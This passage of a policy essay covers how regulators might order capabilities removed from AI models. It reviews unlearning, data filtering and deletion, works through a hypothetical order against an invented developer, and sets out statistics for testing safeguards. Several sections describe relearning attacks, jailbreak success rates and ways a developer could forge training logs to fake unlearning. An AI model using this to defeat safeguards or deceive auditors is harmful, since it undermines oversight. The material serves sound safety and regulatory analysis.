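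The retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This held for RMU and two other methods, across historical dates, general knowledge and WMDP questions. Retraining brought back most of the historical dates even when the researchers had applied RMU to them so heavily that the model's general accuracy fell to 25%.

Deeb and Roger also define removal exactly. Let Y be a question's correct answer, which nobody could guess, θ the weights of a model trained on that answer, and U the unlearning method. U has removed the answer only if the weights it produces, U(θ), reveal nothing about Y. Formally, this means I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where I is mutual information. By this standard, the methods they tested removed little of the knowledge and hid most of it.

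Two of the three methods did much better on made-up birthdays that the researchers had recently taught the model by fine-tuning, with recovery below 35%. A developer could therefore make unlearning look stronger than it is by demonstrating it on newly taught facts. The experiment also works only for separate facts. A skill such as programming is hard to divide into independent pieces, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a developer has removed a skill.

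Other studies found that even less retraining was enough. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning a model unlearned with RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), even harmless fine-tuning for another purpose can undo unlearning, for reasons researchers still don't understand well. A hospital that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its own records, for example, might restore the hazardous knowledge without noticing.

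Some unlearned knowledge can be recovered without any further training. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six unlearning methods and found that rewording a question could often recover the answer. Methods that resisted this tended to damage the model badly. The paper concludes that reliable unlearning lies in a narrow and unstable range between these two failures.

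Researchers have tried to make unlearning harder to reverse by training the model against a simulated attacker. At each training step, they look for the small change to the weights that would best restore the removed knowledge, then train the model to withstand it. This helps only a little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best of these methods withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outside testers attacked them.

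### Making unlearning last through distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that it can also prevent knowledge hidden in the teacher from passing to the student.

Researchers trained a small model on English and Korean text and a second, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster, because its weights still held some of the language. A third model, trained from scratch to imitate the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

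This suggests a way to make unlearning last. A developer can suppress a capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new model from scratch on the suppressed model's outputs. The new model learns the behaviour shown in those outputs but not the hidden knowledge. The result is also a reason for a deletion order to cover successors trained on the original model's outputs, since they may have learned any hazardous skill those outputs showed.

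Training a blank student costs almost as much as building a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which partly damages the suppressed model and then repairs it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

Here α, which is unrelated to the α in RMU, sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0 the model doesn't change, and when both are 1 it becomes an untrained model. More damage makes the unlearning last longer, but the repair then takes more computing. At its strongest, UNDO matched the durability of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computing and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

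Those figures come from small models trained to forget Korean or multiplication. In a test on Google's Gemma-2-2B using the WMDP questions, UNDO made the knowledge slower to return, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little text, only 0.015% as much as Google had used to train it. A large developer could use far more text, but the experiment doesn't show how well UNDO would work if it did.

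### Filtering the training data

The most drastic method, short of permanently destroying the model, is to train a new one without the hazardous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about biological threats. A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and put back those it judged harmless. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

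The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but much worse on WMDP's biology questions, and no better than chance when they couldn't see the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues had first removed the questions that models could guess without knowledge. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so a developer's raw WMDP score can be misleading.

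The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run them could probably continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to collect good training material, which takes money and expertise, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how much of an obstacle this would be.

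Filtering failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles internal signals somewhat as RMU does, did protect models in this test, so the two methods complement each other. But no model resisted when the researchers both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

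O'Brien and colleagues note that a user who can search for the right paper could also read it without the model's help, so the model adds little. This is a fair point about small models that answer multiple-choice questions, but it is weaker for a frontier model, which could explain the paper to a novice, combine it with others and help when an experiment goes wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering suits specialised facts better than general tendencies such as rudeness. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models didn't consistently become harder to misuse, and some became easier to jailbreak. A regulator should therefore be wary of ordering filtering to stop a chatbot from being abusive.

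According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, it is unresolved whether filtering can limit offensive hacking skills without harming defensive security work.

### Evidence from 2026 and the cost of retraining

Newer results suggest that filtering works better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. Undoing the filtering took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing methods applied after training. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier system, so the results may not carry over.

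The same paper describes a case from biology. The developers of Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Researchers later fine-tuned it on those genomes and improved some of the abilities the developers had worried about. Filtering training data makes such abilities harder to restore, but anyone with the weights and the missing data can still try.

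The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. That is a small addition for a developer planning a new model, but a developer ordered to fix an existing model would have to repeat the whole training run to use it.

Most frontier developers already do some filtering of their training data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers they looked at had published precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. A regulator therefore can't assume that a developer's existing filter complies with an order, and would have to ask for these details.

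### Reserving weights for hazardous knowledge

Filtering depends on labelling documents correctly, and cheap labels are often wrong. Shilov and colleagues point out that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The developer therefore removes a lot of harmless scientific text and still misses some hazardous text.

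Their own method, which confines the hazardous subject to reserved weights, handles such errors better. It switches those weights off when the model trains on a document labelled as harmless, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled documents can change any weight, but the researchers found that unlabelled hazardous text mostly changed the reserved ones. Setting the reserved weights to zero after training therefore removes much of what the model learned from that text.

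They tested how much biology text each of their small Wikipedia models needed before it was as good at biology as a model trained normally:

| Method | Tokens needed to restore biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million |
| Reserved weights | 92 million |

The reserved-weights method kept hazardous knowledge out for as long as the strictest filter did and did less damage to the model's knowledge of related subjects, though training took about 6% more computing. The model had only 254 million weights. In separate tests on even smaller models, the amount of hazardous knowledge that leaked into the ordinary weights fell as the models grew, which is encouraging for larger models.

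Removable modules could also make it cheaper to serve different customers. With filtering, a company would have to train five models to offer five versions with different abilities. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports that a single training run with modules closely matched the abilities of filtered models. This could suit a regulator that wanted to withhold virology from the public but not from vaccine researchers.

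### Deleting the model

Deleting the model's weights is the only method that removes a capability completely, provided the developer finds every copy. Deletion needs no research and costs almost nothing to carry out, but the company loses everything it spent on training the model, and customers lose its useful abilities along with the dangerous one.

If the order also requires any replacement to lack the capability, the developer faces the same choice among filtering, unlearning and classifiers as before.

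### Why removal and suppression don't guarantee each other

Bogen and colleagues argue that policymakers often treat removing information and suppressing outputs as one goal, though either can succeed without the other. Suppressing outputs probably won't satisfy a law that requires the removal of particular training data.

Removing training data may still leave the model able to produce the unwanted output. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one patient's records but keeps those of many similar patients. If a user then types in the patient's age, address and other public details, the model may combine these with patterns it learned from the other patients and correctly infer the patient's illness. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* shows the same effect for hazardous biology.

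A developer also has to choose which data to remove, and may miss some or discard too much. Some methods can guarantee the complete removal of particular training data without retraining the whole model, but the developer has to plan for them before training and can't add them to a finished model such as Meta's Llama 3.

Bogen and colleagues also warn that most tests of unlearning examine a model's outputs, which don't reliably show what remains in its weights. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model is an example. Even perfect control over outputs would not prevent all misuse, because a harmless answer can still help someone with a harmful plan.

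These arguments show that no method is guaranteed to work, but the methods can still help. Filtering made hazardous biology knowledge much harder to restore, and RMU stopped the automated jailbreaks that Li and colleagues tried. How much the lack of a guarantee matters depends on what the order requires.

### When suppression may be good enough

Bogen and colleagues accept that suppression could satisfy some laws, depending on details such as whether the unwanted material appears in normal use or only when someone attacks the model in an unusual way. They ask judges and policymakers to set reasonable expectations for a company's best efforts, because no method will give perfect results.

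Deeb and Roger note that safety may not require complete removal, since it could be enough to make the knowledge very hard to reach. They still prefer to test for removal, because researchers have repeatedly overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks.

Li and colleagues argue that unlearning is useful in practice because a company that runs a model on its own servers can apply it before customers use the model, including after a customer has fine-tuned the model. Customers never have the weights, so they can't run the relearning attacks on their own computers. The main remaining risks are jailbreaks, information supplied in the prompt, and theft of the weights.

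On this reasoning, suppression could satisfy the Amsterdam order against Grok, which concerns only the images it produces. It would probably not satisfy the Munich ruling against OpenAI, which treats lyrics stored in the weights as unlawful copies. For an order against a hazardous capability, the answer may depend on whether the company plans to publish the weights. If the model stays on the company's servers, a regulator could reasonably accept unlearning combined with classifiers. If the weights will be published, the relearning results are a strong reason to reject that combination. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that even successful unlearning appears insufficient when a capable model can pick up the missing knowledge from a prompt.

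## Choosing the remedy and writing the order

No developer knows how to remove hacking skill from a finished model without damaging its ordinary programming ability, so a regulator may have to settle for another remedy. The choice depends on the danger, who uses the model and which methods are available.

| Remedy | Facts that favour it | Facts that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access | The harm could be severe, but a group the company can identify, such as network defenders, has a good use for the capability | Anyone can download the weights, or the company can't tell its users apart |
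| Requiring a safeguard | Many people rely on the model for harmless work, and the weights stay on the company's servers | Harmful requests look just like ordinary ones, or the company plans to publish the weights |
| Requiring removal from the weights | The company plans to publish the weights, and the capability depends on rare, specialised knowledge | The capability grows out of general ability, as hacking does |
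| Withdrawal | The harm could be severe, no safeguard yet works, and users can switch to other products | Essential services depend on the model, or other tools give attackers the same help |
| Deletion | The model has little use apart from the harmful one, or owes most of its value to unlawful data | The model has many harmless uses, or other people already hold copies |

It makes sense for regulators to start with how much capability a model adds beyond what is already available, because that can decide whether an order is worth making. If attackers can get the same help from a model that anyone can download, an order against one company protects hardly anybody. But the comparison has to include the hardest tasks the company's model can do, which Anthropic's comparison for Fable 5 did not.

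Severity mostly affects how long a regulator can wait. If a model might help someone poison a city's water, a regulator can justify restricting it on early evidence and correcting the order later. If the model helps people guess passwords, the regulator has time to test a safeguard first.

The facts of a case often favour different remedies. A model may be dangerous, widely used and impossible to repair by changing its weights. The regulator can then combine remedies, for example by restricting access to the dangerous function immediately and lifting the restriction once a safeguard has passed a test.

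### When deletion costs more than the wrong

In *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because one unlawful document can require a whole model to be deleted. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using them, or even a single 500-word blog post, had been unlawful, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4, although the model would translate and write code just as well without that text.

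Courts that make wrongdoers hand over their gains normally take only the profit that came from the wrong. Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion has no such limit, so anyone with a small claim could threaten a company's main asset and demand a large settlement. He thinks the FTC's early orders were probably reasonable, because Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had built specialised models that depended heavily on the disputed data.

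Wilf-Townsend proposes that a judge first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is usually fair. If not, the judge should consider whether the company knew it was breaking the law and whether a filter, fine-tuning or unlearning would be enough. The judge should also weigh the harm from keeping the model against the harm from destroying it, including harm to outsiders. Wilf-Townsend compares this to cases in which a building extends onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand if the intrusion is small, removing it would be expensive and the builder didn't know about it. Kaminski objects in Jotwell that estimating the data's value brings back a difficulty that deletion usefully avoided.

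The first step of this test is no help with a hacking skill learned from lawful programming manuals, because the unlawful share of the data is zero. The later steps still apply, and under them a general-purpose model with millions of harmless users would remain available if a safeguard could control the danger. If every safeguard failed and the model could help cause mass deaths, the balance of harms could justify withdrawing it, even if all its data were lawful.

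### Whether lighter remedies let violators keep the gain

Defenders of deletion reply that a company will break the law again if it can keep what it gained. Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this. A company that deletes unlawful data but keeps the model can use it to help train the next one. Fines are hard to set high enough, and a company may keep profiting from the model after paying one. Some defenders also welcome the harshness of deletion, because agencies have struggled to deter very large companies.

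This reply is strong when a company stole the data that made its model valuable. It is weaker for a general-purpose model whose dangerous skill came from lawful data, because destroying the model would mostly take away value that the company earned honestly. The company may have gained revenue unfairly by releasing the model before it was safe, but a fine can take that away. The defenders are still right about incentives. If the worst consequence of a careless release is an order to add a filter, developers have little reason to build the filter beforehand, so a light remedy probably needs a substantial penalty alongside it.

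### When deletion hits the wrong company

One company may collect the data, another train a model on it, and a third build a product on the model. According to Kaminski's review, Christina Lee objects that deletion often has little effect on the company that did wrong, but can badly hurt others that use the same model for different purposes. For example, an order to destroy models probably had little effect on Rite Aid, because it had not developed its facial recognition system.

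Suppose a marketing firm's tool uses a general-purpose model to write fraudulent emails, and a hospital uses the same model to summarise patients' letters. Deleting the model would disrupt the hospital, while the marketing firm could move to a competitor's model within a day. An order against the firm would be less disruptive and more effective.

Lee's objection is weaker when any user can bring out the dangerous capability. Every product built on the model may then be dangerous, and only the developer can fix them all at once. Withdrawing the model would still hurt innocent customers, which is a reason to repair it where possible. Kaminski notes that Lee accepts that a full recall might be justified if the potential harm is great enough.

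### LabMD and the trouble with "reasonable"

Even a well-chosen remedy fails if a court can't tell whether the company has carried it out. Around 2005, someone installed file-sharing software on the billing manager's computer at LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, against company policy. The software exposed a file containing the personal details of 9,300 people. In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to adopt a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

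A federal appeals court threw out the order in June 2018. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Gerald Tjoflat (2018) wrote for the court. He assumed that the laboratory's poor security was unlawful but held that the order was unenforceable. He imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD had failed to install some measure, x. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme needs x, and an equally qualified expert for LabMD disagrees. The judge can't use the order to decide who is right, so the FTC can't prove a breach by the clear and convincing evidence that the law requires. If the judge demands x anyway, he rewrites the order, and the FTC may come back for y and then z until the court is managing the company. Each violation, or each day of a continuing one, could have cost LabMD up to $41,484.

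Tjoflat also described an order that could have worked, one to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. The law firm Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) noted that most of the FTC's data-security settlements used wording like that in the LabMD order. The ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but it rests partly on the rule that all federal injunctions must describe what they require "in reasonable detail".

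An order to "remove dangerous capabilities" would probably fail in the same way. The company's expert could testify that the capability was gone because the model refused 10,000 requests for attack code. The regulator's expert could answer that a little fine-tuning brought it back. Each would be right under a different meaning of "remove", and they could have a similar argument about "dangerous". Each new jailbreak would then restart the dispute, like x, y or z.

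An order can also be clear but too broad. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* summarises the Rytr order as a ban on any AI product "capable of generating" consumer reviews. Almost every language model can write a review, so an order in those words would have closed Rytr's whole business. The actual ban covered only services dedicated to reviews. The FTC had alleged that the review tool had "no or de minimis legitimate use", according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. That claim would be untrue of hacking skills, so an order against them has to protect their legitimate uses explicitly.

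### A worked order

The company and model in this example are invented. Halden sells Tern 3, a general-purpose model, through an app, a developer service and a fine-tuning service. Two cloud companies run copies under licence, but Halden has not published the weights. Government testers gave people with no hacking experience access to Tern 3 and 20 controllers, the small computers that run pumps and switches in water and power plants. The participants took over nine controllers with Tern 3's help and one with the best other public tool. About 30,000 businesses use Tern 3 to write and repair software.

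The possible harm is severe and the added capability is large, so the regulator has good reason to act. But many businesses rely on the model, Halden controls the copies, and no known method would reliably remove the skill from the weights. The regulator therefore restricts the dangerous function at once and requires a safeguard that passes a test. It keeps withdrawal in reserve and doesn't order deletion. The example assumes a statute that lets the regulator require mitigation, as Article 93 of the EU AI Act does.

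> 1. Capability. A "controller attack" is working code that lets someone change how a water or power controller operates without its owner's permission. The term does not cover finding a flaw, explaining it or writing a repair.

An order that said "Halden must remove dangerous cyber capabilities from Tern 3" would be too vague, like the LabMD order. Listing only the 20 controllers from the government's test would be clear, but Halden could comply by blocking their names and leave every other controller exposed. Allowing Tern 3 to explain flaws does carry a risk, because a skilled attacker could turn a good explanation into an attack, but the testers found that the model's main danger lay in what it did for beginners. Allowing explanations also makes the order easier to defend on free-speech grounds.

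> 2. Products and copies. This order covers Tern 3, every copy of its weights held by Halden or its licensees, and every version anyone makes by altering those weights. It also covers any later model that Halden trains on Tern 3's outputs, until that model passes the test in clause 5. Halden must list these copies and models and their holders within 14 days. Halden must stop supplying any licensee that does not apply the limits in clause 3.

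If the order named only "Tern 3", Halden could fine-tune the model slightly and sell it as Tern 3.1. The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" would cover too much, because even a harmless model trained on a few of Tern 3's answers would stay under the order permanently. This order covers successors but releases any that pass the test.

The regulator should also send separate orders to the two cloud companies, since court orders typically don't bind anyone who was not part of the case. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's Llama, where an order for Meta to delete the model would not apply to the millions of copies other people hold.

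> 3. Interim limits. Within 72 hours, and until Tern 3 passes the test, Halden must block requests for controller attacks, suspend any account that makes five such requests in a day, and close the fine-tuning service for Tern 3. It must not publish the weights. It may exempt organisations that make, run or defend controllers, once it has checked who they are.

A bad version of this clause would be "Halden must not give any foreign national access to Tern 3," which is close to the June order against Anthropic. This wording would cut off a Canadian engineer repairing a water plant but not an American criminal.

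The limit on repeated requests has precedents outside AI. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviews nearly 100 earlier remedies, including a settlement that capped the number of results from Thomson Reuters' tool for finding people and another that limited bulk purchases of JUUL e-cigarettes. A limit won't stop a patient attacker with many accounts, but it makes repeated attempts slower and easier to notice.

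> 4. Deadline. Halden must submit Tern 3 for testing within 60 days. If it fails, Halden has 30 more days to submit it again. If it fails a second time, Halden and its licensees must withdraw it from public use until it passes.

A deadline of "as soon as technically feasible" would give Halden a reason to delay indefinitely, because it sets no date after which Halden would be in breach. A 24-hour deadline would leave time only to switch the model off. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 during the model's 18-day shutdown, so 60 days should be enough to build a safeguard and do some testing, though not to train a new model from scratch.

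> 5. Standard of success. An independent assessor will test Tern 3 as the public uses it, including after customers fine-tune it. Tern 3 passes if beginners using it take over no more test controllers than beginners using the best other tool that was public on the date of this order. Its score on repairing software must also stay above the minimum in the annex. The annex sets the number of testers, their time and their attempts. Halden may publish the weights only if they pass the same test after the assessor has tried to restore the capability by further training.

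The clause states how much imperfect compliance is acceptable and lets Halden choose the method. Wilf-Townsend expects that judges will have to accept some imperfect compliance in orders about generative AI. The wording "Halden must take reasonable measures to prevent controller attacks" would revive the dispute between the experts. "Tern 3 must be unable to produce a controller attack" is clear, but a single successful jailbreak would put Halden in breach, and no amount of testing could prove that no jailbreak exists.

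Without a minimum score on software repair, Halden could pass by making the model useless to defenders. The comparison with other tools uses a fixed date so that Halden can't excuse a weak safeguard by pointing to a reckless competitor's later release.

> 6. Reports. Halden must name a senior executive responsible for compliance. Every 30 days it must report how many requests it blocked, how many customers successfully challenged a block, and every change to the model or its safeguards. It must report any successful controller attack within 72 hours of learning of it. An independent monitor may check the reports against Halden's records.

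A weaker clause would require Halden to train its staff and certify its compliance once a year. An outsider could check that certification no better than Paravision's statement about its deleted models. Chapman and colleagues recommend a senior compliance officer, an outside monitor and measurements tied to the harm. They omit staff training, which is common in FTC settlements, because it has not been shown to improve product design. The LabMD order required outside assessments, but only every two years after the first. On that schedule, Halden might replace its model several times between assessments.

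> 7. Lifting. The limits in clause 3 end on the day Tern 3 passes the test, except that clause 5 continues to govern publication of the weights. Halden must keep meeting the standard until it has retired every covered model, or until the regulator finds that other public tools give beginners the same help. The order ends after two years unless the regulator renews it with new test results.

If the order lasted "until the regulator is satisfied that the risk has been addressed", Halden would have to guess what would satisfy the regulator, as Anthropic had to in June. An official could also use such a clause to extract unrelated concessions. A fixed term of twenty years, common in FTC orders, would be certain but far too long for a capability that many cheap models may have within two years. The second condition lets the regulator, not Halden, decide that the order no longer protects anyone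 and drop it.

> 8. Appeal. The regulator must give Halden its test results and written reasons with this order. Halden may appeal to a court within 14 days, and the court should hear the case within 21 days after that. The limits in clause 3 stay in force unless the court suspends them. Customers who would suffer serious harm may also ask to be heard. Halden must keep a secure copy of every version it replaces until the appeal is over.

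If an appeal automatically suspended the order, Halden could keep selling the dangerous function by filing one. LabMD's order was on hold from 2016 until the court struck it down in 2018, which did little harm because the laboratory had already closed. For a model in daily use, such a delay could defeat the purpose of the order. But if Halden could not appeal at all, a mistaken test might destroy its business before anyone checked the result. The court should also have better evidence of how many people depend on the model if it heard from customers. Companies like Legion LegalTech, which had to bring its own lawsuit over the Fable 5 shutdown, would then have a quicker way to explain what they stand to lose.

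## Testing whether the capability or behaviour is gone

Under the hypothetical order against Halden, the test determines when the limits end and whether Halden has to withdraw Tern 3. A company that reports removing a capability or behaviour could be making any of three claims, and each needs different proof.

| What the company claims | What would support it | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
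| The behaviour is rare in normal use | Few or no harmful answers in a large random sample of real requests | More harmful answers than the order allows |
| The behaviour stays rare when people try to cause it | Skilled attackers fail, although they know how the safeguards work and can change their methods | An attack that works reliably |
| The capability is absent from the weights | The model still fails with its safeguards off and after further training | One clear demonstration of the capability |

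A company's claim that a behaviour is gone can be true in normal use but false under attack, as was perhaps the case after xAI changed Grok in January. A model can also resist attacks while keeping the capability in its weights, as Fable 5 does by using classifiers.

Public scores often mix these claims. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with a new test of whether a model still refuses under common attacks. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests. A single score helps a customer choose between models, but a regulator would need to see the parts separately, since good results on ordinary requests could hide poor results under attack.

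### How many clean tests it takes

Suppose a model gives the forbidden answer to an unknown fraction p of test requests. If the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a model passes all 300 tests it is given, the company can show only that its failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no failures. If the model fails one test, the company needs about 4,700 in total to support the 0.1% claim, and if it fails two, about 6,300.

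The order should fix the number of tests in advance and require the company to report every run. A model that fails an average of once in 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row by luck. If the company ran 14 batches of 3,000 and reported only the best, it would have about a 50% chance of reporting no failures.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends on how many requests the model receives. If users sent an image generator 20,000 undressing requests a day, that rate would produce 20 images a day. The bound also covers only the kinds of request in the sample, so 3,000 tests in English without a failure are weak evidence about requests in Polish.

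### When attackers try again

If a filter blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), the same as in the Fable 5 example. Over 300 attempts, the chance rises to 95%. To keep the chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the filter would have to block about 99.95% of attempts, and a company would need about 5,800 tests without a failure to show that it did.

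Current models are some way from that standard. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. That chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon.

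Real attempts are not independent, though. A 99% block rate could mean that every prompt gets through one time in 100, so repeating any prompt would eventually work. It could also mean that one prompt in 100 gets through every time. In that case, repeating a blocked prompt would never work, but anyone who learned a working prompt would succeed on the first try.

Attackers also learn from each refusal and share what works, so the formula can understate the danger. It can overstate the danger if the company suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the safety research firm FAR.AI, reports an extreme case of sharing in which a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past that model's safeguards in 98–100% of attempts, so someone with the old jailbreak would rarely need a second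 attempt.

Testers have the same problem in reverse. Suppose they write 30 attack prompts and reword each one 100 times to reach 3,000 tests. If the model blocks one version, it will probably block most of the others, so each rewording adds little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with a rough formula:

effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each prompt, and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With m at 100 and ρ at 0.2, the 3,000 tests give about as much information as 144 independent ones. A clean result would then show only that the failure rate is below about 2%, rather than below 0.1%. A regulator should therefore ask how many different methods of attack the testers used, as well as how many prompts they sent.

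### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

A safeguard can also fail by blocking too much. Suppose Tern 3 receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are for help with a controller attack. Halden's classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Each day it blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the requests it blocks are harmful.

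Halden could make the classifier stricter. If the new version caught 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly blocked 5% of harmless ones, it would stop about one more harmful request a day and block about 40,000 more harmless ones. That might be worth it if one controller attack could cut off a city's water, but it would be hard to justify to prevent a minor nuisance.

False alarms could also trigger the penalty in the invented order, which suspends any account that makes five requests for controller attacks in a day. A programmer who sends 200 harmless requests a day would have about a 5% chance of triggering five false alarms each day, and about a 65% chance of being suspended within 20 working days. The false alarms would mainly affect people whose work resembles an attack, such as a consultant who repairs pump software. A test that samples only ordinary customers would miss this, so testers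 should measure false alarms among defenders separately.

Companies like to publish the number of requests they block, but that number alone proves very little. Halden could truthfully report 10,000 blocks a day whether its classifier had stopped 99 attacks or none.

### Why weights can't prove which data made them

Inspecting a model's weights can't confirm that a company has unlearned particular data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the same weights can arise from different data, so a regulator can't tell from the weights alone whether a company used a particular document.

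The reason is that each training step takes a small batch of examples, works out how each one would change the model's weights, and applies the average change. If two examples would raise a certain weight by 2 and 4 units, the weight rises by 3. A different pair that would raise it by 1 and 5 units has the same effect. A real model has far more weights to match, which makes a suitable replacement batch harder to find, but Thudi and colleagues found close enough matches for standard models and datasets of the time.

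A common definition of unlearning could let a company claim success without changing its model. Under this definition, a model has unlearned some data if its weights are close to those of a model that never saw the data. The existing model already meets the definition if other data could have produced the same weights.

Training logs don't solve the problem either. A developer can save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, and record the data used between them. An inspector then starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training with the listed data, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The inspector has to allow small differences because different computers round numbers slightly differently. A dishonest company can exploit this tolerance by looking for a harmless batch of data that gives nearly the same update as each forbidden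 one, and listing the harmless batch in the log instead.

Researchers originally designed such logs to show who had trained a model. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent the whole history, and small errors would build up until the history was no longer credible. But a company pretending to unlearn already has the genuine history and has to alter only some of its steps. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove at most that it followed a particular procedure, and only if outsiders can check.

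The experiments used models far smaller than today's, and a stricter inspection might catch a particular forgery. Still, a regulator shouldn't accept as proof of deletion a comparison of weights, or a log that the company produces after the dispute starts.

### What records and cryptography could add

Records are more useful if the company can't rewrite them. During training, a developer could file with a regulator a cryptographic hash of each dataset and checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the company later swapped one batch for another in its log, the hashes would no longer match. This wouldn't catch a company that falsified its log from the start, but it would stop one from fabricating clean records after receiving an order.

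Thudi and colleagues also suggest verifiable computation, in which a computer produces a mathematical proof that it ran a given program on given data. An outsider can check the proof without repeating the work and, in some versions, without seeing the data. Producing the proof takes much more computing than the original task, so it is probably impractical for a frontier training run. An alternative that needs less computing is a chip that signs a record of the programs it has run, but the inspector has to trust the chip and its maker.

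Even a mathematical guarantee of unlearning can be incomplete. Some unlearning methods for simpler models guarantee that the result will be statistically almost indistinguishable from a model retrained without the deleted data. For any set of possible models, the probability that the unlearned model falls in that set is at most e^ε times the probability for a retrained one, plus δ, and the same bound holds with the two models swapped. Because ε and δ are small, an observer can learn little from the model about whether the developer retrained it or used the unlearning method.

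Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, proved that every approximate method introduced up to then could break this promise when the developer had used the deleted data to choose the model's settings. Developers commonly train several versions with different settings and keep the one that scores best. Suppose a hospital compares two versions of a model that predicts drug doses, and the first scores better only because of one patient's records. If the hospital later removes those records from the first version, the weights may look right for that version, but without the records the hospital would have chosen the second. An order to delete data should therefore cover the records of how the developer chose the model's settings, including the versions it rejected.

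With all these records, a company might prove that it had not used a particular set of files, but the records couldn't prove that a model lacks a skill such as hacking, because a model can pick up that skill from harmless files.

A skill also comes in degrees and depends on the help available. A model might fail to attack a controller in one try but succeed when given a day, a search engine and the controller's manual. A certificate that a skill is gone can therefore only describe the result of a trial. For example, it could state that ten skilled testers, each with 100 hours and a given set of tools, failed to take over any of 60 controllers with the model's help.

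### Trying to bring the capability back

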